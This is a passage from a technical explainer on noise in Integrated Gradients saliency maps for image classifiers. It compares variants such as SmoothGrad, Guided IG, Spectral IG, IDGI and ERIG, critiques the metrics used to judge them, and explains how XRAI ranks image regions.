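The same figure uses the Gini coefficient to measure how strongly each method concentrates its weight on a few pixels at each step. One might hope for high concentration while the output is changing and low concentration while it is flat. Only ERIG has this pattern, and IG's concentration doesn't follow the changes in output. ERIG's designers made the comparison, and concentration doesn't measure whether the favoured pixels are the right ones. The result still supports the view that IG has no mechanism for discounting irregular gradients where the output is flat.

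Scores from a part of the path where the output is flat may still be correct. Over the last half of a path, an object might add 3 to the logit while something in the background subtracts 3. The output would stay flat even though removing either one could change it considerably. Discarding the late scores would then hide two real effects, so a dominant late map is a reason to test those pixels before discarding their scores.

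### Examine the network's gradients

If the noise remains after all these checks, it probably comes from the gradients themselves. Integration smooths them very little. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, measured roughness by expected frequency, which is higher when more of a map's variation occurs over short distances. For a convolutional network trained on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, the value was 0.390 for the plain gradient and 0.396 for IG. For a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, the values were 0.263 and 0.253. Explanations of why gradients are rough are therefore relevant to IG too, although researchers developed most of them for plain gradient maps.

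#### Rapidly fluctuating gradients

ReLU and max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window, make a network piecewise linear. Its gradient is constant within each linear piece and jumps at the boundaries, so two images that look the same can have quite different gradients if they lie in different pieces. Kim, Seo and colleagues (*Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, 2019) credit this explanation for noisy maps to the paper that introduced SmoothGrad (Smilkov and colleagues, 2017), a method that averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. They object that nobody had rigorously verified it.

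Myana and colleagues cite *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi and colleagues, 2017) for the related idea that gradients resemble white noise in deep networks. The evidence on depth is mixed, since Mehrpanah and colleagues found that depth had little effect on how quickly the high frequencies in gradient maps fall off.

Miglani and colleagues tested the stability of IG maps directly and found them unstable. They made ten random changes to each image, shifting each normalised colour value by at most 0.05, and recorded the largest resulting change in the map. This change averaged 0.57 times the size of the original map for Inception-v3, 0.81 for ResNet-50 and 0.71 for VGG-19. The late scores were less stable than the early ones on all three networks.

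Anyone can repeat this test by adding faint noise to the photograph and recomputing the map. If the specks move while the output stays almost constant, they depend on details that hardly affect the prediction. If the output also changes, the model may be sensitive to those details.

#### Irrelevant features that the network passes on

Kim, Seo and colleagues propose that maps are noisy because networks do not filter out irrelevant features. If a background feature produces a positive value, the ReLU passes that value to the next layer, so the gradient can flow back to the background pixels.

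In their main experiment, they covered the top left corner of every training image in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, with a 10 by 10 patch of random pixels. A network trained on these images had nearly the same test accuracy as before, but its gradient maps had non-zero values inside the patch. IG also gave the patch non-trivial attribution, whereas DeepLIFT, which compares the network's internal values with those for a baseline, gave it very little.

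This shows that a map can mark pixels that carry no information about the class, but it is weaker evidence that the scores are spurious in the sense used here. In the comparison of methods, every image had the same patch, so training didn't push the network to ignore changes to it. If changing the patch would alter the output, the model relies on the patch and the scores may be correct. Kim, Seo and colleagues caution that their result doesn't mean all noise falls on irrelevant features.

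In a second experiment, the researchers took 100 images and blocked the network's internal activations for either the object or the background, in random order. They then measured the correct class's lead over the next-highest class. Blocking the object's activations reduced this lead more than blocking the background's. Yet in the examples they inspected, the network's filters passed on object and background features about equally often. They left counting how often this happens to later work.

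They also followed the gradient backwards through Inception V4. In the images they show, the background's share is small in the late layers and grows towards the input. They attribute this growth to repeated multiplication. It fits that explanation, but also others in which each layer adds some roughness.

#### Pooling and strides

*Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2023) traces much of the roughness to the layers that shrink the image. On the backward pass, max-pooling sends the whole gradient to the pixel that had the largest value in its window. A gradient of 4 on a 2 by 2 window becomes 4, 0, 0, 0, whereas average-pooling would give each pixel 1. Strided filters, which skip positions, can also leave a regular pattern.

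In a ResNet50, the gradient's high-frequency content jumped at each max-pooling layer. An untrained copy of the network had similar jumps, and replacing max-pooling with average-pooling reduced the high frequencies. VGG16 gave similar results. Because the pattern appears before training, it can't come entirely from evidence the network has learned to use.

They then removed high frequencies from the gradients. The filtered gradient predicted the effect of small changes to the image almost as well as the full one, and filtering raised IG's insertion score minus its deletion score from 0.24 to 0.31. They had chosen the filter strength to maximise this score on other images. IG did not improve on two other measures. The correlation between its scores and output changes went from 0.39 to 0.38, and its instability rose from 0.72 to 0.76. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) still cites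 pooling as the likely reason that gradient methods perform poorly on convolutional networks.

#### Real reliance on fine detail

Mehrpanah and colleagues argue the opposite, that grain reflects the network's reliance on high-frequency information. By this they mean that the output changes sharply as pixel values change. They argue on theoretical grounds that in images, where neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, these sharp changes appear as fine variation across the gradient map.

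One experiment compared networks that differed only in how smoothly their ReLU functions bend. Across four datasets (two of them Imagenette at different image sizes) and ten random starts for each, sharper functions gave rougher gradient maps on average. On Imagenette, a smooth version lowered the expected frequency of integrated-gradients maps from 0.396 to 0.205.

The experiment is good evidence that the activation function causes part of the grain. It doesn't show that the grain marks the right pixels, because the smooth network is a different model and the experiment didn't alter individual pixels to test their scores. The paper's faithfulness measure can't test this either, because it compares a map's roughness with the plain gradient's, which makes the plain gradient perfectly faithful by definition.

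#### Where the explanations conflict

Muzellec and colleagues call the fine variation an artefact, while Mehrpanah and colleagues treat it as a property of the model, but both trace it to sharp bends in the function. Their disagreement is partly about what size of change counts.

Suppose a max-pooling window has the values 0.80, 0.79, 0.10 and 0.10, and outputs the largest. With a black baseline, the first pixel is the largest along the whole path, so IG gives it a score of 0.80 and the others zero. These scores are correct for tiny changes to the photograph, because only the first pixel then affects the output. But blacking out that pixel lowers the output by just 0.01, to the second pixel's value, while blacking out both lowers it by 0.70. The output depends heavily on the pair, but the choice between the two pixels is almost arbitrary. Specks of this kind can therefore reflect the gradients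 exactly and still mislead readers about how much a single pixel matters.

For vision transformers, the source of the grain is less clear. Muzellec and colleagues found that filtering helped less on a transformer than on convolutional networks, and they suspect a different cause. In a ViT-B16 tested by Mehrpanah and colleagues, the expected frequency was 0.222 for the plain gradient and 0.221 for both IG and SmoothGrad. SmoothGrad's averaging over noisy copies barely changed the roughness, whereas in the Imagenette network it had reduced the expected frequency from 0.390 to 0.286. A comparison of transformers with different activation functions suggests that the architecture matters more here than the activation.

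More recently, Myana and colleagues estimated noise from how far each attribution score departs from its neighbours. They report the negative base-10 logarithm of the variance, so higher values mean less noise. For IG, the values were between 7.2 and 7.6 on three transformers and between 6.0 and 6.9 on three mainly convolutional networks. The measure depends on the overall size of the attribution scores, so a model with smaller outputs can appear less noisy, and the difference may not reflect a real advantage for transformers.

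A useful control is to recompute the map with the model's trained weights replaced by random ones. A regular grid in both maps suggests that the architecture causes it. Irregular speckle in both is harder to interpret, because an untrained network also has rough gradients.

### Symptoms and checks

| Symptom | Likely source | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The sum misses the change in output, or scores shift with more steps | Calculation error | Increase the steps and compare the maps pixel by pixel |
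| Areas of one colour stay empty | Constant baseline | Try a baseline of a different colour |
| Edges stand out and even areas vanish | Blurred baseline | Compare with constant and averaged baselines |
| Specks move with each new noise baseline | Random baseline | Average over more baselines |
| The full map resembles the scores from the flat stretch | Saturation | Plot the output and split the path |
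| Specks move after adding faint noise to the image | Fluctuating gradients | Compare maps of several noisy copies, and their outputs |
| A regular grid appears, even with random weights | Pooling or strides | Compare trained and untrained versions |
| Background scores persist through all these checks | Irrelevant features or real reliance | Replace the background and measure the output |

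## Changing the calculation to get a cleaner pixel map

Several methods change how pixel scores are computed from the gradients without modifying the trained network. SmoothGrad and SmoothTaylor average over noisy copies of the image. Blur IG, Guided IG and Spectral IG integrate gradients along a different path to the image. IDGI and ERIG change how the credit for each step of a path is divided among the pixels.

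### Averaging over noisy copies

SmoothGrad adds fresh random noise to each of $n$ copies of the image, computes a map for every copy and averages the maps:

$$\mathrm{SG}_i(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} M_i(x + \epsilon_k)$$

Here $\epsilon_k$ is the noise and $M$ is any attribution method, originally the plain gradient. Myana and colleagues use 50 copies and a noise level of 10%. Using 50 copies with 200-step IG takes 10,000 gradient calculations instead of 200.

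Averaging 50 independent errors shrinks them by a factor of about 7. It also changes which network the map describes. With enough copies, the averaged gradient is the gradient of a smoothed network, whose output for an image is the original network's average output over noisy versions of that image. In the max-pooling window with values 0.80, 0.79, 0.10 and 0.10, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 makes the first pixel the largest in about 53% of copies and the second in nearly all the others. Their averaged gradients are therefore about 0.53 and 0.47 instead of 1 and 0. This better reflects how close the two pixels' values are, although blacking out either pixel alone still changes the output by at most 0.01.

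SmoothGrad on plain gradients doesn't satisfy completeness. With IG, SmoothGrad's averaged scores sum to the mean output for the noisy copies minus the output for the baseline. If noise lowers the mean class probability from 0.9 to 0.7 and the baseline's probability is near zero, the scores sum to about 0.7.

Smoothing can make a map worse when the evidence is small and scattered. In the Guided IG experiments, Kapishnikov and colleagues measured how well each map separates human-annotated pixels from the rest, using the area under the ROC curve (ROC AUC), which is 0.5 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one. Adding SmoothGrad to IG raised the ROC AUC from 0.655 to 0.773 for an Inception network on ImageNet, but lowered it from 0.833 to 0.637 for a network that detects diabetic eye disease, tested on 165 retina photographs.

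Myana and colleagues also compared the two using equal amounts of computation, giving SmoothGrad with IG 10 copies with 20 steps each. Their noise estimate fell on all six networks. Stability under small changes to the image, measured relative to the size of the map, improved on three and worsened on the other three.

SmoothTaylor, which Goh and colleagues proposed in 2020, combines noisy copies with a difference factor like IG's:

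$$\mathrm{ST}_i(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} (x_i - z_{k,i})\,\frac{\partial F(z_k)}{\partial x_i}, \qquad z_k = x + \epsilon_k$$

Each noisy copy $z_k$ acts as a nearby baseline, so the method needs no black image and only one gradient per copy. But the scores explain only how the photograph differs from its noisy neighbours, not where the whole output comes from. For a linear model, each term is $-\epsilon_{k,i} w_i$, which is positive as often as negative, so the average tends to zero however large the weight is. With normally distributed noise, the method measures curvature, so a pixel with a steady effect on the output can vanish from the map.

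### Taking another path

The general formula for a path method replaces the fixed difference between image and baseline with the pixel's movement at each point of the path:

$$\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\gamma(\alpha))}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{d\gamma_i(\alpha)}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha$$

Here $\gamma(\alpha)$ is the intermediate image. Completeness still holds, but the order in which pixels appear changes how the credit is divided among them. The earlier model adds the evidence from an object (worth 1) and the sky (worth 0.5) and caps the total at 1. On the straight path, the object gets two thirds of the credit. If the object appears first, it gets all the credit because it brings the output to the cap on its own, whereas the two split the credit equally if the sky appears first.

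#### Blur IG

Blur IG, which Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan introduced in 2020, starts from a heavily blurred copy of the photograph and gradually sharpens it. At each step, it multiplies each pixel's gradient by that pixel's change in value. The user sets the maximum blur instead of choosing a baseline colour. The pixel scores sum to the model's output for the photograph minus its output for the most blurred copy.

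Scores in evenly coloured areas stay small, as they do with a blurred baseline, and Kim and colleagues observe that the maps concentrate on high-contrast outlines. The method is also slower than IG. Myana and colleagues measured 9.4 milliseconds per step on ResNet101, compared with 1.6 for IG.

Whether Blur IG beats IG depends on the test. Yang and colleagues compared them on eleven networks. When the test inserted pixels into a black image, IG scored higher on all eleven. When it sharpened a blurred image and measured progress by file size (AIC and SIC), Blur IG scored higher on all eleven. Each method did better on the test that started from its own kind of baseline. But the starting image doesn't fully explain the results, because Blur IG led on SIC for only five networks when the test kept the blurred start but measured progress by structural similarity to the original.

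#### Guided IG

Guided IG, described by Kapishnikov and colleagues, chooses its path as it goes. It postpones changing pixels with large gradients, which is meant to avoid the steep slopes beside the straight path.

1. Start at the baseline and compute the gradient.
2. Among the pixel values that have not yet reached their final level, select the 10% with the smallest absolute gradients.
3. Move only these towards their values in the photograph, and add gradient times movement to their scores.
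4. Recompute the gradient and repeat until every value has arrived.

Guided IG's path can be much longer than a straight line, and its intermediate images mix pixels that have reached their final values with black ones, so they may look unlike anything in the training data. To limit how far the path strays, the user can place $K$ anchors that divide the straight line into $K+1$ segments and run Guided IG on each segment. The path then returns to the line at every anchor, so adding anchors brings the result closer to IG.

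Each step depends on the one before, so the steps for one image can't run in parallel. Myana and colleagues measured 31.7 milliseconds per step, about 20 times as long as IG takes.

On the closed routes described earlier, where every score should be zero by definition, Guided IG's mean squared error was between a fifth and just over a quarter of IG's. On ImageNet with Inception and a black baseline, Guided IG raised the ROC AUC from 0.655 to 0.712 without anchors and to 0.696 with 20 anchors.

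On the retina photographs, by contrast, Guided IG without anchors scored 0.619, below both IG (0.833) and an edge detector (0.643). With 20 anchors it scored 0.863. With black and white baselines on Open Images, another photograph collection, unanchored Guided IG had a higher ROC AUC than IG (0.625 against 0.572) but a smaller SIC area (0.634 against 0.694). With 40 anchors, it scored higher than IG on both measures, at 0.634 and 0.734. Kapishnikov and colleagues suggest 20 anchors as a reasonable default.

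The capped model shows how moving pixels with small gradients first can make the attribution worse. Suppose the sky covers many more pixels than the object, so that each sky pixel has a smaller gradient. Guided IG then brings in the whole sky before the object. This raises the sky's share of the credit from a third to a half, even though blacking out the sky doesn't change the output.

#### Spectral IG

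Spectral IG introduces large image structures before fine detail. It treats the difference between image and baseline in each colour channel as a matrix and applies singular value decomposition. This writes the matrix as a sum of simple patterns, each made from one vertical and one horizontal profile. A pattern's singular value $\sigma_j$ gives its strength, and the strongest patterns usually correspond to broad shapes. The path is

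$$\gamma(\alpha) = x' + \sum_j \phi_j(\alpha)\,\sigma_j u_j v_j^{\top}$$

where $u_j$ and $v_j$ are the profiles and $\phi_j$ rises from 0 to 1 as pattern $j$ fades in. Kim and colleagues start each pattern at $(1-\omega)(1-\sigma_j/\sigma_1)$ and complete it a distance $\omega$ later. With their setting of $\omega = 0.4$, the strongest pattern fades in over the first 40% of the path. A pattern half as strong fades in between 30% and 70%, and one a tenth as strong between 54% and 94%. Setting $\omega = 1$ gives ordinary IG.

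The decomposition happens once per image, and the whole method took about 16% longer than IG in Kim and colleagues' timing.

Intermediate images can contain pixels outside the normal brightness range. For example, a 2 by 2 image might have three white pixels and one black corner, with a black baseline. Just before the second pattern starts, the black corner has risen to 0.41 and the opposite corner to 1.09, which is brighter than white. The black pixel later returns to zero, but if its gradient changed in the meantime, it keeps a nonzero attribution score. IG always gives pixels equal to the baseline a score of zero. This method removes that limitation, but its path passes through artificial images.

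Kim and colleagues tested Spectral IG on three datasets with three networks each. It scored highest on the difference between insertion and deletion scores in seven of the nine combinations. Blur IG scored highest in one of the other two, and SAMP, which searches for a path that concentrates the attribution scores, scored highest in the other. On ImageNet with VGG16, Spectral IG scored 0.374, Blur IG 0.326, Guided IG 0.281 and IG 0.240.

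These results support the choice of path for natural photographs, but they come from the method's designers. Kim and colleagues also caution that the link between a pattern's strength and its importance is empirical. A decisive detail may be small, such as the texture that distinguishes two similar breeds, and it gets little credit if the output has already saturated by the time the detail appears.

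### Dividing the credit for each step differently

IDGI and ERIG can use IG's straight path. At each step $k$, they record the change in output $\delta F_k$ and divide it among the pixel values with weights that sum to one:

$$\text{score}_i = \sum_k w_{k,i}\,\delta F_k$$

The pixel scores sum to exactly $F(x) - F(x')$, even with only a few steps. The completeness gap is therefore always zero, so users can no longer use it to detect calculation error and have to compare maps computed with different numbers of steps instead.

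#### IDGI

IDGI replaces each step of the path with a step along the gradient that produces the same change in output. Such a step moves pixel $i$ by $g_i\,\delta F / \sum_j g_j^2$. Multiplying this by the gradient $g_i$ gives the weight

$$w_i = \frac{g_i^2}{\sum_j g_j^2}$$

In the four-pixel example, where the gradient is $(5, -4, 3, -3)$ and the output changes by 1, a single IDGI step gives scores of 0.42, 0.27, 0.15 and 0.15. The absolute values of IG's scores sum to 15, whereas IDGI's sum to 1.

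IDGI also adds almost nothing where the output is flat, because $\delta F$ is close to zero there. This suppresses the scores from late in the path that dominate many IG maps, but it also hides real effects that cancel each other out.

IDGI adds little computation time, about 1.9 milliseconds per step. When Yang and colleagues applied it to the paths of IG, Guided IG and Blur IG, every measure improved on all eleven networks. For InceptionV3 with IG's path, the insertion score rose from 0.348 to 0.478 and the ROC AUC from 0.679 to 0.811.

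IDGI does not satisfy linearity, the property that the map for a weighted sum of two models is the same weighted sum of their maps. It also gives incorrect scores for a single linear model. If the four-pixel model is linear, blacking out the second pixel raises the output by 4, yet IDGI gives that pixel a positive score of 0.27.

#### ERIG

ERIG starts from the idea that weights should be as even as possible unless the gradients give a reason to concentrate them. Myana and colleagues maximise the entropy of the weights, a measure of how evenly they are spread, while requiring the weighted average of the squared gradients to reach a minimum. They use squares because a small random change to pixel $i$ makes the output vary in proportion to $g_i^2$. The solution is a softmax:

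$$w_i = \frac{\exp(g_i^2/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(g_j^2/\tau)}$$

A low temperature $\tau$ gives nearly all the credit to the largest gradients, and a high one spreads it evenly. Myana and colleagues tried values from 0.001 to 1,000 and chose 3. ERIG takes 2.0 milliseconds per step, about 25% longer than IG.

They also prove a bound on how much the map can change when the image changes slightly. The part of the bound that comes from shifting weights is proportional to $1/\tau$, so a higher temperature $\tau$ makes the map more stable. In the extreme case the map is uniform, so its weights don't shift, but it gives no information about individual pixels.

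IG and IDGI give a score of zero to a pixel that the network never receives, because its gradient is zero. In ERIG, this pixel still gets a positive weight because $\exp(0) = 1$. ERIG therefore lacks the Sensitivity(b) property and adds a faint, even layer of spurious score under the whole map, though rescaling the map for display largely hides this layer.

ERIG's scores also depend on the units of brightness. In the four-pixel example with $\tau = 3$, one ERIG step gives the first pixel 94% of the credit. If the same model takes brightness values from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, its gradients become ten times smaller. IG and IDGI give the same scores as before, but ERIG's become 0.259, 0.251, 0.245 and 0.245. Restoring the original map requires dividing $\tau$ by 100. A temperature that works for one model may therefore not work for another with a different input scale.

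#### What happens to the signs

IDGI and ERIG both use non-negative weights, so at each step every pixel's score has the same sign as the change in output. If the output rises along the whole path, the map has no negative scores. In the photograph of a cat and a dog, IG gave the dog's box a negative total in the map for "cat". If the probability of "cat" rises at every step, IDGI or ERIG would show the dog as evidence for "cat". These maps are better read as showing how sensitive the output is to each pixel, but not whether the pixel raises or lowers it.

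Myana and colleagues tested a version of ERIG that multiplies each weight by the sign of the gradient. On ResNet101, the intersection over union with the object's outline rose from 0.162 to 0.251, but the AIC area fell from 0.661 to 0.438. The same trade-off appeared on all six networks. In their explanation, gradients on the object tend to keep their sign along the path, while those on the background alternate in sign and cancel. The signed weights no longer sum to one, so the method also loses completeness.

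### Six methods on the same networks

Myana and colleagues ran the most recent common test, which compared six methods on six ImageNet networks. They have an interest in the result, because they designed ERIG, introduced the noise measures and chose the temperature after seeing how it affected the same kinds of test.

Their main noise measure, LINV-C, looks at each 3 by 3 block of the map. It multiplies the centre by 4, the four side neighbours by −2 and the corners by 1, then adds the results. The sum is zero where scores are constant or change at a steady rate, and large where they alternate. Averaging the squared sums and dividing by 36 gives an estimated noise variance $\sigma^2$, and

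$$\text{LINV-C} = -\log_{10}\sigma^2$$

A higher value means a cleaner map, and each one-point increase means the variance is a tenth as large. The table lists this measure alongside the AIC area and the intersection over union (IoU) with the object's outline. Higher is better in every column.

| Method | ResNet101: LINV-C | AIC | IoU | MobileNetV4: LINV-C | AIC | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
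| IG | 6.59 | 0.684 | 0.078 | 5.97 | 0.602 | 0.083 |
| Blur IG | 6.65 | 0.635 | 0.064 | 6.51 | 0.667 | 0.068 |
| Guided IG | 7.97 | 0.550 | 0.045 | 6.60 | 0.584 | 0.050 |
| IDGI | 9.43 | 0.657 | 0.021 | 10.09 | 0.722 | 0.031 |
| SmoothGrad | 10.14 | 0.401 | 0.129 | 7.85 | 0.409 | 0.136 |
| ERIG | 16.81 | 0.661 | 0.162 | 18.13 | 0.723 | 0.162 |

The noise in a method's map can't predict its AIC ranking. On ResNet101, IG has the noisiest map and the highest AIC. On MobileNetV4, IG's map is again the noisiest, but its AIC ranks fourth. ERIG has the cleanest map on that model and the highest AIC, ahead of IDGI by only 0.001.

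On ResNet101, IG ranked first only on AIC. Its insertion score was 0.395, compared with 0.492 for IDGI and 0.489 for ERIG, and both also did better on deletion. Across all networks and all three ranking tests, ERIG led the strongest competitor by an average of only 0.44%, which Myana and colleagues describe as comparable performance.

Guided IG and SmoothGrad give the clearest evidence that cleaning a map does not necessarily make it more faithful. On all six networks, both had a higher LINV-C and a lower AIC than IG. SmoothGrad always had the lowest AIC of the six methods, although its maps always overlapped the object better than IG's did. Someone judging the maps by their appearance or by the object's outline would therefore have preferred SmoothGrad to IG, despite its lower AIC.

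SmoothGrad did much better in a test on FunnyBirds, a set of synthetic bird images whose parts a program can remove. The test compares each part's total score with the drop in the class logit when that part is removed. A result of 0.5 means no relationship, and 1 means the two rankings always agree. SmoothGrad had the best result on two of the three networks, with 0.709 on VGG16 (0.670 for IG) and 0.780 on a vision transformer (0.650 for IG). Because this test adds up the scores over a whole part, it depends less on individual pixel scores than AIC does, so a map can do poorly on AIC and still do well here.

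IDGI has the lowest IoU here, although Yang and colleagues found that it located objects better than IG. They measured this with ROC AUC, which depends only on the order of the scores, whereas the IoU test penalises maps with a few extreme scores. The low IoU is therefore weak evidence of how well IDGI ranks object pixels above background pixels.

### Why small or even scores look clean

Myana and colleagues rescale maps for the overlap test and for display, but their noise measures depend on the original size of the scores. Dividing every score by 10 divides the variance by 100 and raises LINV-C by 2. Dividing IG's scores on ResNet101 by about 130,000 would therefore raise its LINV-C from 6.59 to ERIG's 16.81 without changing the displayed map.

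ERIG's scores are small by construction. If the output rises steadily by 1 and the weights are nearly even, each of the 268,203 colour values in a 299 by 299 image gets a score of about 0.000004. IG's scores can be far larger because its positive and negative off-path terms cancel only when the scores are added up. Part of the gap in LINV-C therefore comes from the size of the scores rather than from speckle, but the published values aren't enough to determine how much.

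Evenness also raises LINV-C. A completely uniform map has no variance, so its LINV-C is infinite, whatever parts of the image the network uses. Myana and colleagues found that LINV-C keeps rising with the temperature, while overlap and scores on the ranking tests peak at an intermediate temperature and then fall. The correct map of the checkerboard model, at the opposite extreme, gets the worst LINV-C possible for scores of its size.

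The main stability results have the same problem with scale. Myana and colleagues changed each image slightly in 50 random ways and recorded the largest change in the map. On ResNet101, this change was about 8,000 times smaller for ERIG than for IG. A relative measure, which divides by the size of the map and the size of the image change, reduced the advantage to a factor of 28. That is still a large gain, but an even layer of score also makes a map more stable by this measure.

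On a vision transformer trained to recognise pet breeds, ERIG had the smallest absolute change of the six methods but the largest relative change, at 26.0 compared with 10.2 for IG.

Myana and colleagues support LINV by showing that it ranks methods much as the absolute stability measures do, with rank correlations of 0.91 to 0.93. Some agreement is expected, because both depend on the size of the scores. The correlation between LINV-C and relative stability was 0.52, and only 0.17 without ERIG. A fairer noise comparison would first put all maps on the same scale, for example by dividing each by its standard deviation, which also removes any constant layer.

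Smaller scores can't explain every case in which a cleaner map did worse. On EVA-02, replacing ERIG's black baseline with Gaussian noise raised LINV-C from 20.1 to 23.9, but the IoU fell by three quarters. On ResNet101, lowering the temperature along the path raised LINV-C from 16.8 to 19.8, but the IoU fell from 0.162 to 0.042. The IoU test rescales every map, so smaller scores didn't cause these losses. The AIC area rose slightly in both cases, which is another reason not to treat IoU as a measure of faithfulness. Myana and colleagues advise using LINV only alongside tests of fidelity and localisation.

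### Cleaned maps as input to XRAI

XRAI can take pixel scores from methods other than IG, and Kapishnikov and colleagues tested it with Guided IG. The table gives the ROC AUC for ImageNet with Inception and for Open Images with a ResNet.

| Input to XRAI | ImageNet: black | Black and white | Two random | Open Images: black | Black and white | Two random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.765 | 0.820 | 0.843 | 0.631 | 0.697 | 0.747 |
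| Guided IG, no anchors | 0.829 | 0.854 | 0.843 | 0.718 | 0.714 | 0.674 |
| Guided IG, 20 anchors | 0.819 | 0.852 | 0.851 | 0.719 | 0.764 | 0.744 |

Guided IG improves XRAI considerably over IG when the baseline is black. Most of that advantage disappears with two random baselines, and on Open Images unanchored Guided IG is then clearly worse than IG. Averaging IG over two random baselines improved XRAI at least as much as switching to Guided IG with a black baseline, and IG's steps can run in parallel.

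The ERIG paper and the main IDGI experiments test only pixel maps. The non-negative weights in both methods could cause a problem for XRAI, which averages the scores within each segment. With IG, neighbouring scores of opposite sign cancel in that average. In the four-pixel example, the scores of 3 and −3 sum to zero, which is correct if the model is linear, because blacking out both pixels leaves the output unchanged. IDGI gives the same pair 0.31 of the credit. A region map built from IDGI scores would mark a patch that has no effect as a whole, even though the pixel map looked cleaner.

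## Grouping pixels into regions with XRAI

XRAI keeps the IG scores but ranks patches of the image by their average score instead of ranking single pixels. Averaging is meant to cancel misleading scores of opposite sign within a patch while real evidence adds up. Kapishnikov and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a balloon, in which some areas with high pixel scores drop out of the region map because those scores sum to nearly zero. How well this works depends on how the errors of neighbouring pixels are related and on the patch boundaries.

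### Two baselines

XRAI runs IG twice, once from a black image and once from a white one, and combines the two maps so that both dark and bright pixels receive scores. In a photograph of a black beetle, for example, IG with only a black baseline gives almost no attribution to the beetle's dark centre and highlights bright background pixels instead.

A colour value of 0.1 on the beetle's shell differs from black by 0.1 and from white by −0.9. If a darker shell raises the model's output for "beetle", the gradient is negative. Multiplying this gradient by −0.9 gives the pixel a large positive score in the white run, while multiplying it by 0.1 gives a small negative score in the black run.

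Kapishnikov and colleagues point out that the two distances add up to 1 for any colour, and conclude that every pixel has an equal chance of contributing. This is only partly right, because the differences have opposite signs, which leaves the partial blind spot at mid-grey described earlier.

The XRAI paper rejects random baselines as an alternative to black and white because the map would change from run to run and random colours can add patterns of their own. In its tests of plain IG on ResNet50, four random baselines gave larger areas under both information curves than black and white did (0.623 against 0.575 for SIC, 0.636 against 0.579 for AIC), but black and white located objects better. In the later Guided IG experiments, XRAI itself located objects better with two random baselines than with black and white. The best argument for the black and white pair is that it gives the same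 map every time and needs only two runs of IG.

### Cutting up the image

The segments come from an algorithm that Felzenszwalb and Huttenlocher published in 2004. It starts with every pixel as its own component and goes through the pairs of neighbouring pixels in order of colour difference, smallest first. When a pair connects two different components $C_1$ and $C_2$, the algorithm merges them if the pair's colour difference $d$ satisfies

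$$d \le \min\left(\mathrm{Int}(C_1) + \frac{k}{|C_1|},\; \mathrm{Int}(C_2) + \frac{k}{|C_2|}\right)$$

Here $|C|$ is the number of pixels in a component and $\mathrm{Int}(C)$ is the largest colour difference across which the algorithm has already merged pixels inside it. Patches with more internal variation can therefore merge across larger differences than even ones. The constant $k$, called the scale, controls how readily small components merge. If colours run from 0 to 255, two perfectly even patches of 100 pixels each can merge across a difference of up to 0.5 at a scale of 50, and up to 12 at a scale of 1,200.

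According to scikit-image's *skimage 0.17.2* documentation, the user can control the number of segments only indirectly, through the scale parameter, and segment size can vary greatly within an image depending on local contrast. For example, an overexposed sky may form one huge segment next to hundreds of tiny ones in a tree.

XRAI segments the image six times, at scales of 50, 100, 150, 250, 500 and 1,200, and pools the segments. Kapishnikov and colleagues chose this design so that the result would not depend on one scale setting. Each run covers the whole image, so every pixel belongs to six segments in the pool. XRAI then discards segments smaller than 20 pixels. A cat's face might be a segment at scale 100 and part of a whole-cat segment at 1,200, and XRAI uses the attributions to choose which to add to the map first.

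Finally, XRAI widens each remaining segment by 5 pixels. Segment borders tend to follow edges in the image, where IG often gives neighbouring pixels scores of opposite sign. The earlier edge filter, for example, gave two neighbouring pixels scores of −0.8 and 0.9. Fifty such pairs along a vertical border add up to −40 on one side and +45 on the other. Without widening, the two segments would rank at opposite ends, even though the edge as a whole contributes only +5. Widening puts both columns of pixels in both segments, so their scores mostly cancel before XRAI compares the segments' averages.

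### Choosing the regions

XRAI starts with an empty mask $M$ and adds one segment at a time. In each round it calculates a gain for every remaining segment $s$:

$$g_s = \frac{1}{|s \setminus M|}\sum_{i \in s \setminus M} A_i$$

Here $A_i$ is the IG score of pixel $i$, and $s \setminus M$ is the set of pixels in segment $s$ that are not yet in the mask $M$. The gain is the average score of these new pixels. XRAI adds the segment with the highest gain to the mask and repeats the calculation until the mask covers the image or no segments remain. It ranks pixels by the order in which they enter the mask.

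In a made-up example, a model's output for "cat" is 0.52 higher on a 1,300-pixel image than on the baselines, so the IG scores sum to 0.52. The segments are the cat's face, the whole cat, a dog and the background. The gains in the table are per 1,000 pixels and don't account for the widening step.

| Segment | Pixels | Sum of scores | Gain in round 1 | Gain in round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat's face | 200 | +0.70 | 3.50 | in the mask |
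| Whole cat | 500 | +0.80 | 1.60 | 0.33 |
| Background | 400 | +0.02 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Dog | 400 | −0.30 | −0.75 | −0.75 |

XRAI selects the face in the first round. In the second, the whole cat would add only 300 new pixels, whose scores sum to 0.10, for a gain of 0.33. This is still higher than the gain from the background or the dog. The final order is face, rest of the cat, background, dog. A map of the top 15% of the area shows the face, and a map of the top 38% shows the whole cat.

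The background's rank depends on keeping the scores' signs. Suppose its positive scores sum to +0.46 and its negative scores to −0.44, for an absolute total of 0.9. In a pixel map that shows absolute values, the background would look busy, with an average of 2.25 per 1,000 pixels. If the cat's scores were all positive and the dog's all negative, averaging absolute values in XRAI would change the order to face, background, dog, rest of the cat. Software that takes absolute values before the region step prevents most of the cancellation that XRAI relies on.

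The dog ranks last even though, by these scores, the model relies on it three times as heavily as on the rest of the cat. XRAI ranks regions by their evidence for the class, so those with the strongest evidence against it come last. A viewer who assumes the last regions are the least important would misread the map. Reversing the sign of every score and rerunning the selection would put the dog first.

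PAIR's library only needs a function that returns the model's gradients, so users can run XRAI on models from any software framework.

#### Two formulas for the gain

A footnote in the XRAI paper mentions a second version of the gain, which uses the union of the segment and the mask instead of the new pixels alone. The natural reading is an average over everything the mask would contain after the addition:

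$$g'_s = \frac{1}{|s \cup M|}\sum_{i \in s \cup M} A_i$$

The printed algorithm uses the first formula, but Kapishnikov and colleagues state that they used the union for their reported results and that the first formula can give better results.

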